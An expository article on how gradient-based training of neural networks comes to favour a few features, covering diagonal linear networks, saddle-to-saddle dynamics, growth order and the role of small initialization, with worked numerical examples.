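# Winner-take-all feature selection in gradient-based training

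## What competes during training and what counts as winning

In winner-take-all feature selection, a few of the many properties of the data that could help a neural network with its task come to dominate its weights, while the weights for the rest stay close to their initial size. A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights. Training runs examples through it, measures the error of its predictions with a single number, the loss, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. This procedure, called gradient descent, has no explicit step for selecting features, but selection can still result from it, and mathematicians have proved when it does for some small networks.

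### The terms

A *feature* is a property of the input that the network can use, such as floor area in a network that predicts the rent of a flat. Mathematically, it can be a single input coordinate (the area column), a direction (a weighted mix of area and number of rooms) or a frequency (a seasonal cycle in rents). A *neuron* is one hidden unit with its incoming and outgoing weights. It multiplies each input by an incoming weight, adds the products, applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum, and passes the result on through its outgoing weights. The common ReLU function replaces negative sums with zero, so a neuron with weight 1 on area and −1 on distance to the station responds only when the number for area exceeds the number for distance.

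The *residual* is the part of the target that the network does not yet predict. If the target is a rent of 1,000 and the network predicts 700, the residual is 300. Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025) point out in *Alternating Gradient Flows* that the neurons of a two-layer network affect one another's training only through the residual.

*Gradient flow* is gradient descent in the limit of infinitely small steps, which turns training into a differential equation. For one weight θ and the loss ½(θ − 1)², the equation is dθ/dt = 1 − θ, and a weight that starts at zero follows the curve 1 − e^(−t). Most theorems in this field are about gradient flow. Practical training takes finite steps, usually on random batches of data, so these theorems describe an idealized version of it.

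*Small initialization* means starting with weights so small that the network's first outputs are close to zero. For example, the product of two weights of 0.001 is one millionth. *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes this idea exact by multiplying a fixed set of starting weights by a number *s* and studying what happens as *s* goes to zero.

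The size of the starting weights helps determine which of two regimes training falls into. In the *feature-learning regime*, the hidden weights change direction substantially, as when a neuron that starts with a random mix of inputs ends up tuned to floor area. In the *lazy* or kernel regime, they barely move, and the network fits the data through many tiny adjustments. *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) gives the example of a network that judges whether two inputs are the same or different. In the lazy regime, its hidden weights stay near their starting values with no clear structure, and the network needs more training data. The relative size of the layers' weights also matters. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position* that when one layer starts with much larger weights than the next, it receives almost no gradient and stays nearly fixed,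 which also makes training lazy. Winner-take-all selection belongs to the feature-learning regime, since no feature can gain a large lead if the hidden weights barely move.

The *active set* contains the features or neurons that have grown large enough to affect the output. The others are dormant. If three neurons have weights of overall size 1.2, 0.001 and 0.0008, only the first is active. From a small initialization, every neuron starts dormant, and Kunin and colleagues describe training as alternating between plateaus and drops in the loss. During each plateau, the dormant neurons slowly change direction and grow until one becomes active. The loss then drops, and a new plateau begins. Each plateau lies near a saddle point, where the gradient vanishes although the loss could still fall, so the pattern is usually called saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

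### Three contests

"Competition" between features or neurons is shorthand for a comparison of their growth rates. Researchers use the term for three different comparisons, and "winning" means something different in each.

In the first kind of competition, features compete to determine the network's output. The clearest example is the diagonal linear network, in which each input coordinate has its own chain of weights and the product of the chain is that coordinate's coefficient. A coordinate wins if its coefficient is the first to grow from the tiny starting scale *s* to a size that matters. For chains of three weights, Zhao and colleagues write the time this takes as distance/(speed × *s*). The speed is the strength of the feature's correlation with the target, and the distance depends only on the proportions of its starting weights. A feature with speed 2 and distance 3 therefore needs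 1.5/*s* units of time, while a feature with speed 1 and distance 1 needs only 1/*s* and wins despite being the weaker predictor. Once the winner has fitted what it can, the residual changes and the features compete again, so a feature loses permanently only if it is still near zero when nothing remains to fit.

The second contest takes place inside one neuron. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that add two whole numbers and keep the remainder after division by a prime *p*. The features are frequencies, and every neuron starts with a random mixture of all of them. A frequency wins when the magnitude of every other frequency in that neuron has fallen below some small fraction of its own. In the experiments with *p* = 23 and 512 neurons, each neuron ended with a single frequency, but together the neurons covered all 11 available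 frequencies. So a feature can lose in most neurons and still be present in the network, which is impossible in the first contest.

In the third case, several neurons compete to represent the same feature. Pinson (2026), in *It's not a Lottery, it's a Race*, analyses classifiers with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, in which groups of neurons turn toward a shared direction. Neurons that start closer to that direction grow faster, and winning means ending with large weights. The network learns the feature whichever neuron wins, but the competition determines how many neurons carry it and which of the others someone could later delete with little loss of performance. Of these authors, only Pinson uses the phrase "winner-takes-all" for the effect.

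The contests can happen at the same time. Kunin and colleagues trained a network on modular addition, using an input encoding that contained three frequencies with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5. The network learned the frequencies in order of strength (the first contest), and each neuron specialized in one of them (the second). A claim that "the strongest feature wins" is therefore hard to assess without knowing which outcome it refers to.

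### Amplification and suppression

Two separate mechanisms can turn a feature's small lead into dominance. With *amplification*, a feature grows faster as it gets larger. With *suppression*, a feature the network has learned shrinks the residual that drives the growth of other features.

Ordinary linear regression has no amplification. It gives each feature one weight θ, and gradient flow takes the form that Nam and colleagues use as their baseline:

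dθ/dt = E[x²] · (S − θ)

Here S is the weight's target value and E[x²] is the average square of the input. If both are 1, a weight at 0.01 grows at a rate of 0.99 and a weight at 0.0001 grows at 0.9999. The larger weight therefore has no advantage, and it grows slightly more slowly.

Now let the coefficient be a product of two weights, *a* and *b*, as in a network with two layers:

da/dt = b · E[x²] · (S − ab)

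db/dt = a · E[x²] · (S − ab)

The size of each weight now multiplies the growth rate of the other. If the two weights are equal, their product u = ab grows at the rate 2u(1 − u), or about 0.02 when u is 0.01 and about 0.0002 when u is 0.0001. The product that is 100 times larger therefore grows about 100 times faster, which Nam and colleagues describe as a rich-get-richer property. With independent inputs, the equations have exact solutions.

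How much a feature's early lead grows depends on the *growth order*, the number of small weights multiplied together in the feature's contribution. With two weights, early growth is exponential, so the ratio between two features changes only if one correlates more strongly with the target. With three or more weights, growth is faster than exponential, and the feature that starts larger increases its lead in relative terms even when both correlate equally with the target.

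How much learning one feature suppresses another depends on how correlated the two are. Suppose that rent in one city depends only on floor area, with coefficient 1, and that the number of rooms has a correlation of 0.5 with area (both scaled to unit variance). At the start of training, the covariance with the residual is 1 for area and 0.5 for rooms. Once the network has learned area, the residual is zero, so the covariance for rooms also falls to zero. In a second city, rent equals area plus 0.5 times closeness to the station, and these two features are uncorrelated. The starting covariances are again 1 and 0.5, so they don't distinguish the two cities, but after the network has learned area, the covariance for closeness is still 0.5.

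Neither amplification nor suppression fully produces winner-take-all selection alone. Linear regression in the first city has suppression without amplification. Both weights start to grow at once, and the weight on rooms climbs to about 0.19 before falling back to zero. Replacing each weight with a product that starts at one millionth lowers that peak to roughly 0.001. In the second city, products of weights give amplification without suppression. The coefficient for area grows first and the one for closeness grows later, but both reach full size if training lasts long enough. For one feature to remain the winner, there must also be suppression, or training must end before the slower features grow.

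Some of the proofs contain only amplification, with no interaction between the competing features. In the analysis by He and colleagues, the growth of each frequency in each neuron depends only on that frequency's own magnitudes and phases, so the "winner" is the one that grows fastest. The equations hold while the weights are small and the network's output is still nearly uniform, so they don't explain what later stops the slower frequencies from catching up.

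Pinson's account includes both unequal growth and a shared slowdown. Early on, while the error is roughly constant, the weights of each neuron in a group grow exponentially, at a rate proportional to the cosine of the angle between the neuron and the shared direction. The best-aligned neurons then reduce the error. Because the error drives growth across the whole group, every neuron's growth slows, and those that were behind stay behind. The derivation assumes that each neuron responds to a fixed set of examples and that angles change slowly compared with sizes. These assumptions are most plausible before the loss drops.

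In the work of Zhao and colleagues and of Kunin and colleagues, amplification and suppression alternate. Amplification occurs on the plateaus, where the residual hardly changes and the dormant parts grow independently. Suppression occurs when a part becomes active and changes the residual for all that remain. Small initialization keeps the two phases separate. In the three-weight case, the waiting time grows like 1/*s* while the fitting time does not depend on *s*, so for small enough *s* almost nothing else can grow while the newest winner settles.

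With starting weights of ordinary size this separation fails, because the network's output is substantial from the first step. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models Beyond Small Initialization*, prove that a harsher kind of competition then appears. Their target depends on the input only through a few perpendicular directions, and they track "mass", the average squared size of the weights. Training first fits the mean of the target, and this nearly fixes the total mass. From then on one part of the network can grow only at another's expense. Mass moves from irrelevant directions into the relevant ones, and later from neurons spread across several relevant directions to neurons aligned with a single one. In a simplified version with a favoured mass *p* and a competing mass *q*, the equation is

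d/dt log(q/p) = −κ(1 − p)

where κ is the favoured part's advantage. The ratio falls for as long as *p* is below 1. A dormant feature under small initialization merely fails to grow, whereas here the loser shrinks toward zero. Weight decay, a standard penalty that steadily pulls all weights toward zero, makes the shrinkage exponential; without it the simplified model gives a much slower decline, in proportion to 1/t. The theorem covers a slightly modified gradient flow with weight decay, though ordinary gradient descent showed the same stages in the authors' simulation.

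In the three contests above, the winner emerges over the course of training from gradient descent on the loss, whereas in competitive learning and winner-take-all circuits a built-in rule sets the winner. In *Invariance of Competition Outcomes in Hypergraph Competitive Dynamics* (2026), for example, neurons inhibit one another directly, and at suitable settings only the neuron with the largest input remains active. A top-k activation also uses a built-in rule, keeping the k largest responses in a layer and setting the others to zero on every input.

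### What is at stake for interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out what a trained network computes by analyzing its weights and activations. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) expect a theory of training to support that work. Feature selection is one reason to want such a theory, because we can't always determine from the final weights alone why a network learned some features and not others. A missing feature may have been useless for the task, or it may have been useful but started a little too small. When a neuron responds to only one feature, the random seed may have determined which one, and some neurons end up representing several features.

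## A two-feature example with exact solutions

The smallest model that shows selection has two features, x₁ and x₂, and predicts the target y as b₁x₁ + b₂x₂. Each coefficient b is a product of two weights, u and v, which start equal and positive. All variables have mean zero, and the loss is half the mean squared error. If c is the covariance of a feature with the residual, the equations for a product of two weights become

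du/dt = v · c

dv/dt = u · c

The two weights therefore stay equal, and by the product rule their product follows

db/dt = (u² + v²) · c = 2b · c

The factor b produces the amplification, and any suppression must come through c. The examples below differ in how c changes during training.

### Uncorrelated features

Let both features have variance 1 and no correlation with each other, and let s be a feature's covariance with the target, or its strength. Once the coefficient has reached b, the covariance that remains is c = s − b, so

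db/dt = 2b(s − b)

This is the logistic equation, the textbook model of a population that grows exponentially until it nears a ceiling. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, derived it for linear networks with one hidden layer and solved it:

b(t) = s · e^(2st) / (e^(2st) − 1 + s/b(0))

The coefficient reaches half its final value at t = ln(s/b(0) − 1)/(2s). For strengths of 1 and 0.5 and a start of b(0) = 0.000001, this happens at about t = 6.9 for the stronger feature and t = 13.1 for the weaker one, or after roughly 690 and 1,310 steps of gradient descent with a step size of 0.01. At t = 6.9, the weaker coefficient is still only 0.001. At t = 9.2, the stronger coefficient has reached 99% of its final value and the weaker one 2%.

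Ordinary regression from zero, with one weight per feature, shows no such delay. Both coefficients reach half their final values at t = 0.69, whatever their strengths, because a weaker feature grows more slowly but has a smaller final value. The gap of 6.2 in the product model comes from the long period of exponential growth from a tiny initial value, and every hundredfold reduction in b(0) widens it by another 2.3. The rise from 10% to 90% of the final value takes 2.2/s units of time from any small start, so the loss curve has long plateaus and comparatively sudden drops.

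The exclusion here is temporary. The network uses one feature if training stops at t = 9 and both if it stops at t = 20.

Saxe and colleagues obtained the exact solution by choosing starting weights that keep the features from interacting in the hidden layer. Random starting weights don't have this property, but in their simulations, linear networks with small random weights still followed the solution closely, apart from some delay. A network with tanh neurons, whose response flattens for large inputs, behaved similarly on the same task, though Saxe and colleagues expected this to depend on the problem.

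Their full network can also exclude features permanently in a way that the two-feature model can't. If it has fewer hidden neurons than there are features to learn, it learns only the strongest features, and every other stationary solution is unstable. A weak feature may then never be learned, even though it is uncorrelated with the others and learning it would have lowered the loss.

### Redundant features

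Now let the second feature be a copy of the first at half the scale, x₂ = x₁/2, and let the target be y = x₁. The two columns could be the same floor area in two units, one twice as large as the other. They carry identical information, and either could fit the target perfectly. With x₁ at variance 1, the residual is R · x₁, where R = 1 − b₁ − b₂/2, and the equations become

db₁/dt = 2b₁ · R

db₂/dt = b₂ · R

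The logarithm of b₂ therefore grows exactly half as fast as the logarithm of b₁, at every moment and whatever R does. If both start at b(0), it follows that

b₂ = √(b(0) · b₁)

Training stops when R reaches zero, that is, when b₁ + b₂/2 = 1. Combining the two conditions gives the final coefficients:

| Model and start | Final b₁ | Final b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression from zero | 0.80 | 0.40 |
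| Products, b(0) = 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.29 |
| Products, b(0) = 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Products, b(0) = 0.000001 | 0.9995 | 0.001 |

The starting covariances do not distinguish this example from the previous one. In both, the second coefficient rises to about 0.001 while the first grows rapidly. The second coefficient then continued to 0.5 in the previous example, but in this one it stays at 0.001 permanently.

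The total growth of b₂ is fixed in advance. Over the whole of training, the logarithm of b₂ increases by the integral of R, and the logarithm of b₁ increases by twice that. Because b₁ grows from one millionth to about 1, its logarithm increases by 13.8. The logarithm of b₂ therefore increases by 6.9, so b₂ grows by a factor of 1,000. Once R is zero, more training adds nothing to the integral, and the coefficients don't move along the line b₁ + b₂/2 = 1, because every point on it fits the data equally well. The exclusion of b₂ is permanent only for these data. If later examples broke the link between the two columns, b₂ could start growing again, from 0.001 instead of one millionth.

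How small the starting value must be depends heavily on the gap in strength. With x₂ = 0.9x₁, the same calculation leaves b₂ at about 0.21 from a starting value of one millionth. Reducing b₂ to 0.001 would take a starting value of about 10⁻³⁰. So for practical starting weights, "the strongest feature takes everything" is a good description of a network with two factors per coefficient only when one feature is clearly stronger.

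### Growth order

The growth order is 2 in the examples so far because each coefficient is the product of two small weights. To see what a third factor changes, we can take two identical features, x₁ = x₂ = y, and start each of the first feature's weights 10% larger than the second's.

With two factors, each weight obeys du/dt = u · c, with the same c for both features. The ratio of the weights therefore never changes, and a 10% lead stays at 10%. The coefficients end at 0.55 and 0.45, so the features share the target almost evenly.

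With three equal factors, the coefficient is a³ and each weight obeys da/dt = a² · c. While the network's output is still negligible, c stays at 1 and the equation is da/dt = a². Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, use this equation as their simplest example of a rich-get-richer process. Its solution is

a(t) = 1/(1/a(0) − t)

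which becomes infinite at t = 1/a(0). If the smaller weight starts at ε and the larger at 1.1ε, the larger one diverges at t = 0.909/ε. At that moment the smaller has reached 1/(1/ε − 0.909/ε) = 11ε, so it has grown only 11-fold.

In the network, a₁ and a₂ stay finite because c falls to zero once the first feature has fitted the target. The difference 1/a₂ − 1/a₁ still stays constant throughout, and this determines the final state. With ε = 0.01, the second coefficient starts at one millionth, as before, and finishes at about 0.001, while the first finishes at 0.999. The first feature therefore does nearly all of the fitting because of the same 10% lead that made almost no difference with two factors.

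As initialization shrinks, the order of learning comes to depend only on the strength of each feature in the data, not on the random starting weights. With two factors, a feature of strength s takes a time of about ln(1/b(0))/(2s) to become active. Multiplying b(0) by 10 subtracts ln 10 from the logarithm, which matters less the smaller b(0) is. To reach half-height at the same time as a feature of strength 1 that starts at 10⁻⁶, a feature of strength 0.5 must start 500 times larger. If the stronger feature starts at 10⁻¹², the weaker one must start 500,000 times larger, and random starting weights rarely differ by that much.

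With three factors, the waiting time is 1/(s · a(0)), which matches the distance-over-speed formula of Zhao and colleagues for equal starting weights. Shrinking all the starting weights together lengthens every waiting time by the same factor, so the features still activate in the same sequence. The feature with the largest product of strength and starting weight activates first. A feature of half the strength therefore activates first if its weights start more than twice as large, which is common when starting weights are random. The starting weights matter even more at higher orders. At order 4, a feature of half the strength activates first if its weights start more than 1.41 times as large. Kunin and colleagues find the same difference between order 2 and higher orders for neurons in two-layer networks. The growth a dormant neuron must accumulate before it activates is logarithmic in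 its starting size at order 2 and follows a power law at higher orders.

The same equations appear in population biology. *Mathematical Models of Evolution and Replicator Systems Dynamics* (Bratus, Drozhzhin and Yakushkina, 2026) compares species that copy themselves at a fixed rate with species that copy themselves faster as their own frequency rises. At fixed rates, the fittest species always takes over, but when the rate rises with frequency, the survivor is the species with the largest product of fitness and starting frequency. Early in training, before c changes, the relative sizes of the coefficients in the two-factor network follow the fixed-rate equation, and the relative sizes of the weights in the three-factor network follow the frequency-dependent equation, up to a rescaling of time.

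Zhang and colleagues tested the distinction by making all strengths equal. In a linear network, which has order 2, every plateau after the initial one disappeared, as expected if only differences in strength separate the learning times. They ran the same test on linear self-attention, a simplified form of the layer that lets language models combine information from different positions in a text. Its units, called heads, each multiply three sets of weights. The plateaus became shorter but did not disappear, because the heads still started from different random values. Adding heads also shortened the plateaus, because the largest of many random starting values lie closer together. Widening the linear network, by contrast, had little effect.

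Two duplicate features are mathematically equivalent to two parallel pathways through a network that can each supply the same feature, so a small lead for one pathway has the same consequence. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) describes an experiment that created such a lead on purpose by impairing one of two four-layer pathways for the first 150 passes through the data, by analogy with suturing one eye of a young animal. The unimpaired pathway learned all the features.

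The three-factor result depends on small steps. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks*, calculate the sharpness of the possible solutions, meaning the steepest curvature of the loss around them. Gradient descent with step size η cannot settle where the sharpness exceeds 2/η. For the three-factor duplicates, their formula gives a sharpness of 3 when one feature carries the whole signal and 2.38 when the two share it equally. A step size between 0.67 and 0.84 therefore rules out the winner-take-all solution but leaves the even one stable. In their simulations of such networks, one pathway first outgrew the other, as gradient flow predicts, and then training began to oscillate and moved part of the signal back to the other pathway. With two factors, the sharpness is the same for every split, so large steps do not favour sharing.

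### Correlated features as competing species

Most pairs of features are neither uncorrelated nor perfect copies. Write r_i for the covariance of feature i with the target and M_ij for the covariance between features i and j. The covariance of feature i with the residual is then r_i − M_i1 · b₁ − M_i2 · b₂, and the two-factor model becomes

db₁/dt = 2b₁(r₁ − M₁₁b₁ − M₁₂b₂)

db₂/dt = 2b₂(r₂ − M₂₁b₁ − M₂₂b₂)

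These are the Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use for species that share a habitat. Berthier (2022), in *Incremental Learning in Diagonal Linear Networks*, interprets r_i as the growth rate of a species on its own and M_ij as the effect of one species on another. Positively correlated features compete, and negatively correlated features help each other. Berthier's theorem covers the cooperative case for any number of features.

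To find out what happens to the second feature, suppose that both have variance 1 and correlation ρ, and that the network has just learned the first, so that b₁ = r₁. The second feature's covariance with the residual is then r₂ − ρr₁. If this is positive, the second feature grows after all. If it is negative, its coefficient shrinks. Keeping the covariances with the target at 1 and 0.5, and the start at one millionth, gives four different outcomes:

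| Correlation ρ | Covariance left for feature 2 | What b₂ does next | Final b₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | Reaches half-height at t = 13.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | Reaches half-height at about t = 16.5 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0 | Falls very slowly from about 0.001 | 0 |
| 0.8 | −0.3 | Falls exponentially | 0 |

A correlation of 0.5 corresponds to the city in which rent depends only on floor area. The coefficient for rooms, b₂, shrinks from about 0.001, whereas the coefficient of a redundant copy stays near that value. Rooms vary partly independently of area, so even a small b₂ adds some error, and gradient flow reduces b₂ at a rate proportional to b₂². The first halving takes about 670 units of time, nearly 100 times as long as it took to learn area. In a finite training run, this slow decay would be hard to distinguish from a coefficient that stays near 0.001.

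In ecology, competition can also make history decisive. *Exact Fixed-Point Constraints in Neural-ODEs* (2026) uses a standard example:

dx/dt = x(3 − x) − 2xy

dy/dt = y(2 − y) − xy

Either species can exclude the other, depending on their starting populations, only if each holds back its competitor more strongly, relative to their growth rates, than it holds back itself. This cannot happen in least squares, because the entries M_ij are covariances and M₁₂² cannot exceed M₁₁ · M₂₂. With two factors and positive starting values, the starting values can therefore change the order and timing of learning, but they can change the final coefficients only when the features are perfectly redundant, so that M₁₂² = M₁₁ · M₂₂. Perfect redundancy is normal when there are more features than training examples, and the theorems for diagonal linear networks cover that case. *Survival of the Fittest Representation*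 (2024) examines experimentally whether the ecological equations also describe a nonlinear network trained on modular addition.

### When a loser returns with the opposite sign

In the last row of the table, where the correlation is 0.8, the least-squares solution is b₁ = 1.67 and b₂ = −0.83, so the model's final value of zero for b₂ is not the best fit. Rents could behave this way if tenants paid for area but, among flats of equal area, paid less for those with more rooms. The number of rooms would then correlate positively with rent but have a negative coefficient. The model can't reach this solution because its weights start equal and stay equal, so b = u², which cannot be negative. It stops with 20% of the target's variance unexplained.

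The obstacle disappears if u and v start at different values, as random weights almost always do. The sum u + v grows at the rate c while the difference u − v shrinks at the same rate, and the coefficient is

b = ((u + v)² − (u − v)²)/4

When c is negative, the sum shrinks, the difference grows, and eventually b changes sign. A losing feature therefore comes back with the opposite sign if its covariance with the residual has turned negative and its weights did not start exactly equal in size.

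The coefficient b₂ approaches its final negative value slowly. Let u start at 0.001 and v at 0 for both features. At first, b₂ rises to about 0.0003 because rooms correlate positively with rent. The network learns area at about t = 7.6, and b₂ starts to fall. It crosses zero near t = 20 and reaches half of its final value only around t = 45. Part of this delay comes from the early rise, which training must undo before b₂ can become negative.

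The same restriction applies to a feature that is already active. Kunin and colleagues point out that u² − v² stays constant under gradient flow, so an active coefficient can change sign only by first becoming dormant again. With three factors of generic starting size, Zhao and colleagues show that the time a sign change takes grows in inverse proportion to the starting scale. The other active features settle long before that, while the sign of the first is effectively fixed. However, in a simulation of a related model that Zhao and colleagues started at a scale of 10⁻⁶⁰, one coefficient did change sign between steps 3,000 and 4,000.

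## Proofs for diagonal linear networks

The two-feature model above is a small diagonal linear network, and for networks of this kind mathematicians have proved what happens from the start of training to the end. With d inputs and L layers, such a network computes

k₁x₁ + k₂x₂ + … + k_d x_d

where each coefficient k_i is the product of its own chain of L weights. It can represent the same functions as ordinary linear regression, so any difference in outcome comes from training. The difference matters most when there are more features than training examples, because many sets of coefficients then fit the data perfectly.

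### From the end point to the whole path

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, worked out the end point for the squared loss. They write each coefficient as w₊² − w₋² and start both weights at α, so the coefficient starts at zero and can take either sign. They prove that if gradient flow reaches zero error, it stops at the perfect fit that minimizes

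Q(k) = α² · Σ q(k_i/α²), with q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z · arcsinh(z/2)

For large α, Q is proportional to the sum of the squared coefficients. As α shrinks to zero, Q becomes proportional to the sum of their absolute values, the l1 norm. Minimizing the l1 norm tends to set many coefficients to exactly zero. Of all the perfect fits using the two redundant floor-area columns, the ordinary regression solution (0.80 and 0.40) has the smallest sum of squares, and the limit of the product model (1 and 0) has the smallest l1 norm.

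The l1 limit helps when few features matter. If only r of d features are relevant, the minimum-l1 fit needs on the order of r · log d examples to generalize well, whereas the minimum-l2 fit needs on the order of d. But a two-layer network approaches this limit very slowly, because the gap between the rescaled Q and the l1 norm shrinks like 1/ln(1/α²), which is 0.07 for α = 0.001 and 0.036 for α = 0.000001. Woodworth and colleagues find that networks with three or more layers have the same l1 limit but come close to it with starting weights of practical size.

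An end point doesn't reveal which features were active along the way. Pesme and Flammarion (2023), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks*, derived the whole path for two layers. As α shrinks, the network stays near zero for longer and longer, so they measure time in units of ln(1/α). For each feature they keep a running total s_i, the integral over time of its covariance with the residual. In the limit of vanishing α, the totals obey three rules:

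- s_i always lies between −1 and 1.
- While s_i is strictly between −1 and 1, the coefficient k_i is zero.
- k_i can be positive only when s_i = 1, and negative only when s_i = −1.

Pesme and Flammarion prove that these rules determine a unique path. The coefficients stay constant at one saddle point, then jump to the next, until they reach the minimum-l1 fit. At each saddle, the nonzero coefficients have the values that fit the data best while all the others are zero. As α goes to zero, the real trajectory converges uniformly to this path on any time interval that excludes the jumps. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and in their experiments convergence became much slower after each saddle.

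The path is simplest when the features are nearly uncorrelated and a few coefficients of clearly different sizes generate the target. The network then learns one feature at a time, from the largest coefficient to the smallest. Each feature activates at a rescaled time of about 1/|k_i| and then stays active.

Pesme and Flammarion learned after submitting their paper that their procedure already existed in compressed sensing, the recovery of sparse signals from few measurements. Researchers in that field called it the adaptive inverse scale space method and used it to solve l1 problems directly.

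### The algorithm for deeper networks

Zhao and colleagues extend the result to any number of layers and to a wider class of two-layer models. They replace the thresholds 1 and −1 with t_i⁺ and −t_i⁻. These growth times depend on the architecture and, from three layers on, also on the starting weights. Their algorithm starts with every k_i and s_i at zero and repeats four steps:

1. For each feature, multiply its values by the residuals and add up the results over the samples. The sum u_i is the feature's speed.
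2. For each dormant feature, divide the remaining distance by the speed. The distance is t_i⁺ − s_i if the speed is positive and t_i⁻ + s_i if it is negative.
3. Activate the feature with the shortest time δ, and add δ · u_i to every dormant feature's total.
4. Refit all active coefficients by least squares, without letting a coefficient that was already active change sign. Any coefficient that ends at zero becomes dormant.

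The algorithm stops when the residual is zero. Steps 1 to 3 describe the selection phase, when the loss plateaus, and step 4 describes the learning phase, when the loss drops. The learning phase is too short to move the dormant features, so a feature that loses one round starts the next with the progress it has made. If its speed has changed sign, it starts to lose that progress.

Zhao and colleagues call the restriction in step 4 sign-locking. Conserved quantities keep a feature's weights on a curve through their tiny starting point, as they do for products of two weights. A shrinking positive coefficient therefore stops at zero and can become negative only after another long selection phase.

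For a product of two weights, both growth times equal 1 whatever the starting weights are. For a product of three positive weights that start in proportions a, b and c, with c the smallest, the positive growth time is

t⁺ = ∫ dx / (√(x² + a² − c²) · √(x² + b² − c²)), from x = c to ∞

The negative growth time t⁻ is the same integral from −∞ to c. If a = b = √2 and c = 1, then t⁺ = π/4 ≈ 0.79 and t⁻ = 3π/4 ≈ 2.36. At equal speed, this feature takes three times as long to acquire a negative coefficient as a positive one.

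Zhao and colleagues prove that the algorithm stops after finitely many rounds, at the perfect fit that minimizes a weighted l1 norm, in which the size of each positive coefficient is multiplied by t_i⁺ and the size of each negative one by t_i⁻. They also prove that, as the starting scale goes to zero, gradient flow passes arbitrarily close to the result of every round and ends at the last one. In a deep network, the growth times depend on the random start, so two runs on the same data can end with different features.

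### A worked example with three features

Take two training samples, (1, 0, 0.8) with target 1 and (0, 1, 0.8) with target 0.5. The targets are exactly feature 1 plus half of feature 2. With all growth times equal to 1, the algorithm gives the following path:

| Rescaled time | Event | Coefficients afterwards | Residuals | Speeds of features 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Training starts | (0, 0, 0) | 1, 0.5 | 1, 0.5, 1.2 |
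| 0.833 | Feature 3 activates | (0, 0, 0.9375) | 0.25, −0.25 | 0.25, −0.25, 0 |
| 1.5 | Feature 1 activates | (0.5, 0, 0.625) | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Every feature starts with a distance of 1 to cover. Dividing this by their speeds gives times of 1, 2 and 0.833, so feature 3 activates first. The best fit using only feature 3 has a coefficient of 0.9375, which predicts 0.75 for both samples. This is too low for the first sample and too high for the second by the same amount, so features 1 and 2 now have speeds of equal size and opposite sign.

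Features 1 and 2 now move at the same speed, 0.25, so their running totals determine which activates first. Feature 1 has reached 0.833 and needs another 0.167, which takes 0.667 units of time. Feature 2 has reached 0.417 but is now moving toward −1, so it has 1.417 left to cover and would need 5.667 units. Feature 1 therefore activates first, at time 0.833 + 0.667 = 1.5, and together with feature 3 it fits both samples perfectly.

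Feature 2 never activates in this network, even though it was used to generate the targets. The network's coefficients have an l1 norm of 1.125, compared with 1.5 for the coefficients that generated the targets.

In a two-layer network whose coefficients all start at one millionth, one unit of rescaled time is ln(1,000) ≈ 6.9 units of training time under gradient flow on half the summed squared error. The limiting theory therefore predicts the two activations at about t = 5.8 and t = 10.4. Feature 3 is 0.8 times the sum of the other two features, so the logarithm of its coefficient grows by 0.8 times the combined growth of the logarithms of theirs. Feature 2's coefficient therefore ends at about 0.000035, not exactly zero.

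A different starting point can reverse the selection. Suppose the growth time of feature 3 is 1.7 instead of 1. In a three-layer network, this could happen if the weights of feature 3 started about 40% smaller than those of the other features. Feature 1 then activates at time 1 and feature 2 at time 2. Feature 3 never activates, and the network ends at (1, 0.5, 0). Both networks make the same predictions on the training data, but they would disagree on a new input where the relationship between feature 3 and the other two did not hold.

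### What the theorems require

| Condition | What breaks without it |
|---|---|
| Vanishing initialization, with all weights shrinking in proportion | Selection and learning overlap, so several features grow at once. If some features' weights shrink faster than others', the l1 norm becomes a weighted one even with two layers. |
| Gradient flow | Finite steps let the weights drift off the curves that produce sign-locking. |
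| A solvable system, in which some coefficients fit every sample exactly | The residual never reaches zero, so the algorithm of Zhao and colleagues never meets its stopping condition. |
| A unique next winner in every round | Step 3 does not determine which of the tied features activates. |
| Generic data | Several fits can share the smallest norm, or a dormant feature can sit exactly at its threshold with zero speed, which leaves its next move undetermined. |
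| Generic starting weights, for two layers | A feature may be unable to reach positive coefficients, or negative ones. |
| A single smallest weight in each feature, for three or more layers | The integral for one growth time becomes infinite, so one sign is out of reach on the time scale of the theorem. |

For the wider class of two-layer models, each coefficient must be an analytic function of its weights with a single critical point, at zero. At that point it must have one direction of steepest upward curvature and one of steepest downward curvature, because these set the growth times. It must also be unbounded, since a bounded coefficient might be unable to reach the value the data require.

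Vanishing initialization is the hardest condition to meet in practice. In the limiting theory for two layers, a dormant coefficient that starts at b grows to b^(1 − s) by the time its running total reaches s. When feature 3 activates in the worked example, the running total for feature 1 is 0.833. If feature 1 started at 10⁻⁶, it has already grown to about 0.1, so there is no clean plateau between the two activations. It would have to start at 10⁻⁶⁰ to be as small as 10⁻¹⁰ at that point.

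A small change to the example shows why the data must be generic. If the third feature were 0.5 in both samples, feature 1 would activate first, and features 2 and 3 would then reach their thresholds at the same time. The minimum-l1 fit would also not be unique, because (1, 0.5, 0), (0.5, 0, 1) and every mixture of the two have a norm of 1.5. Pesme and Flammarion exclude such coincidences by assuming that the columns of the data are in general position. This assumption holds with probability one for data from a continuous distribution but fails when columns are duplicated.

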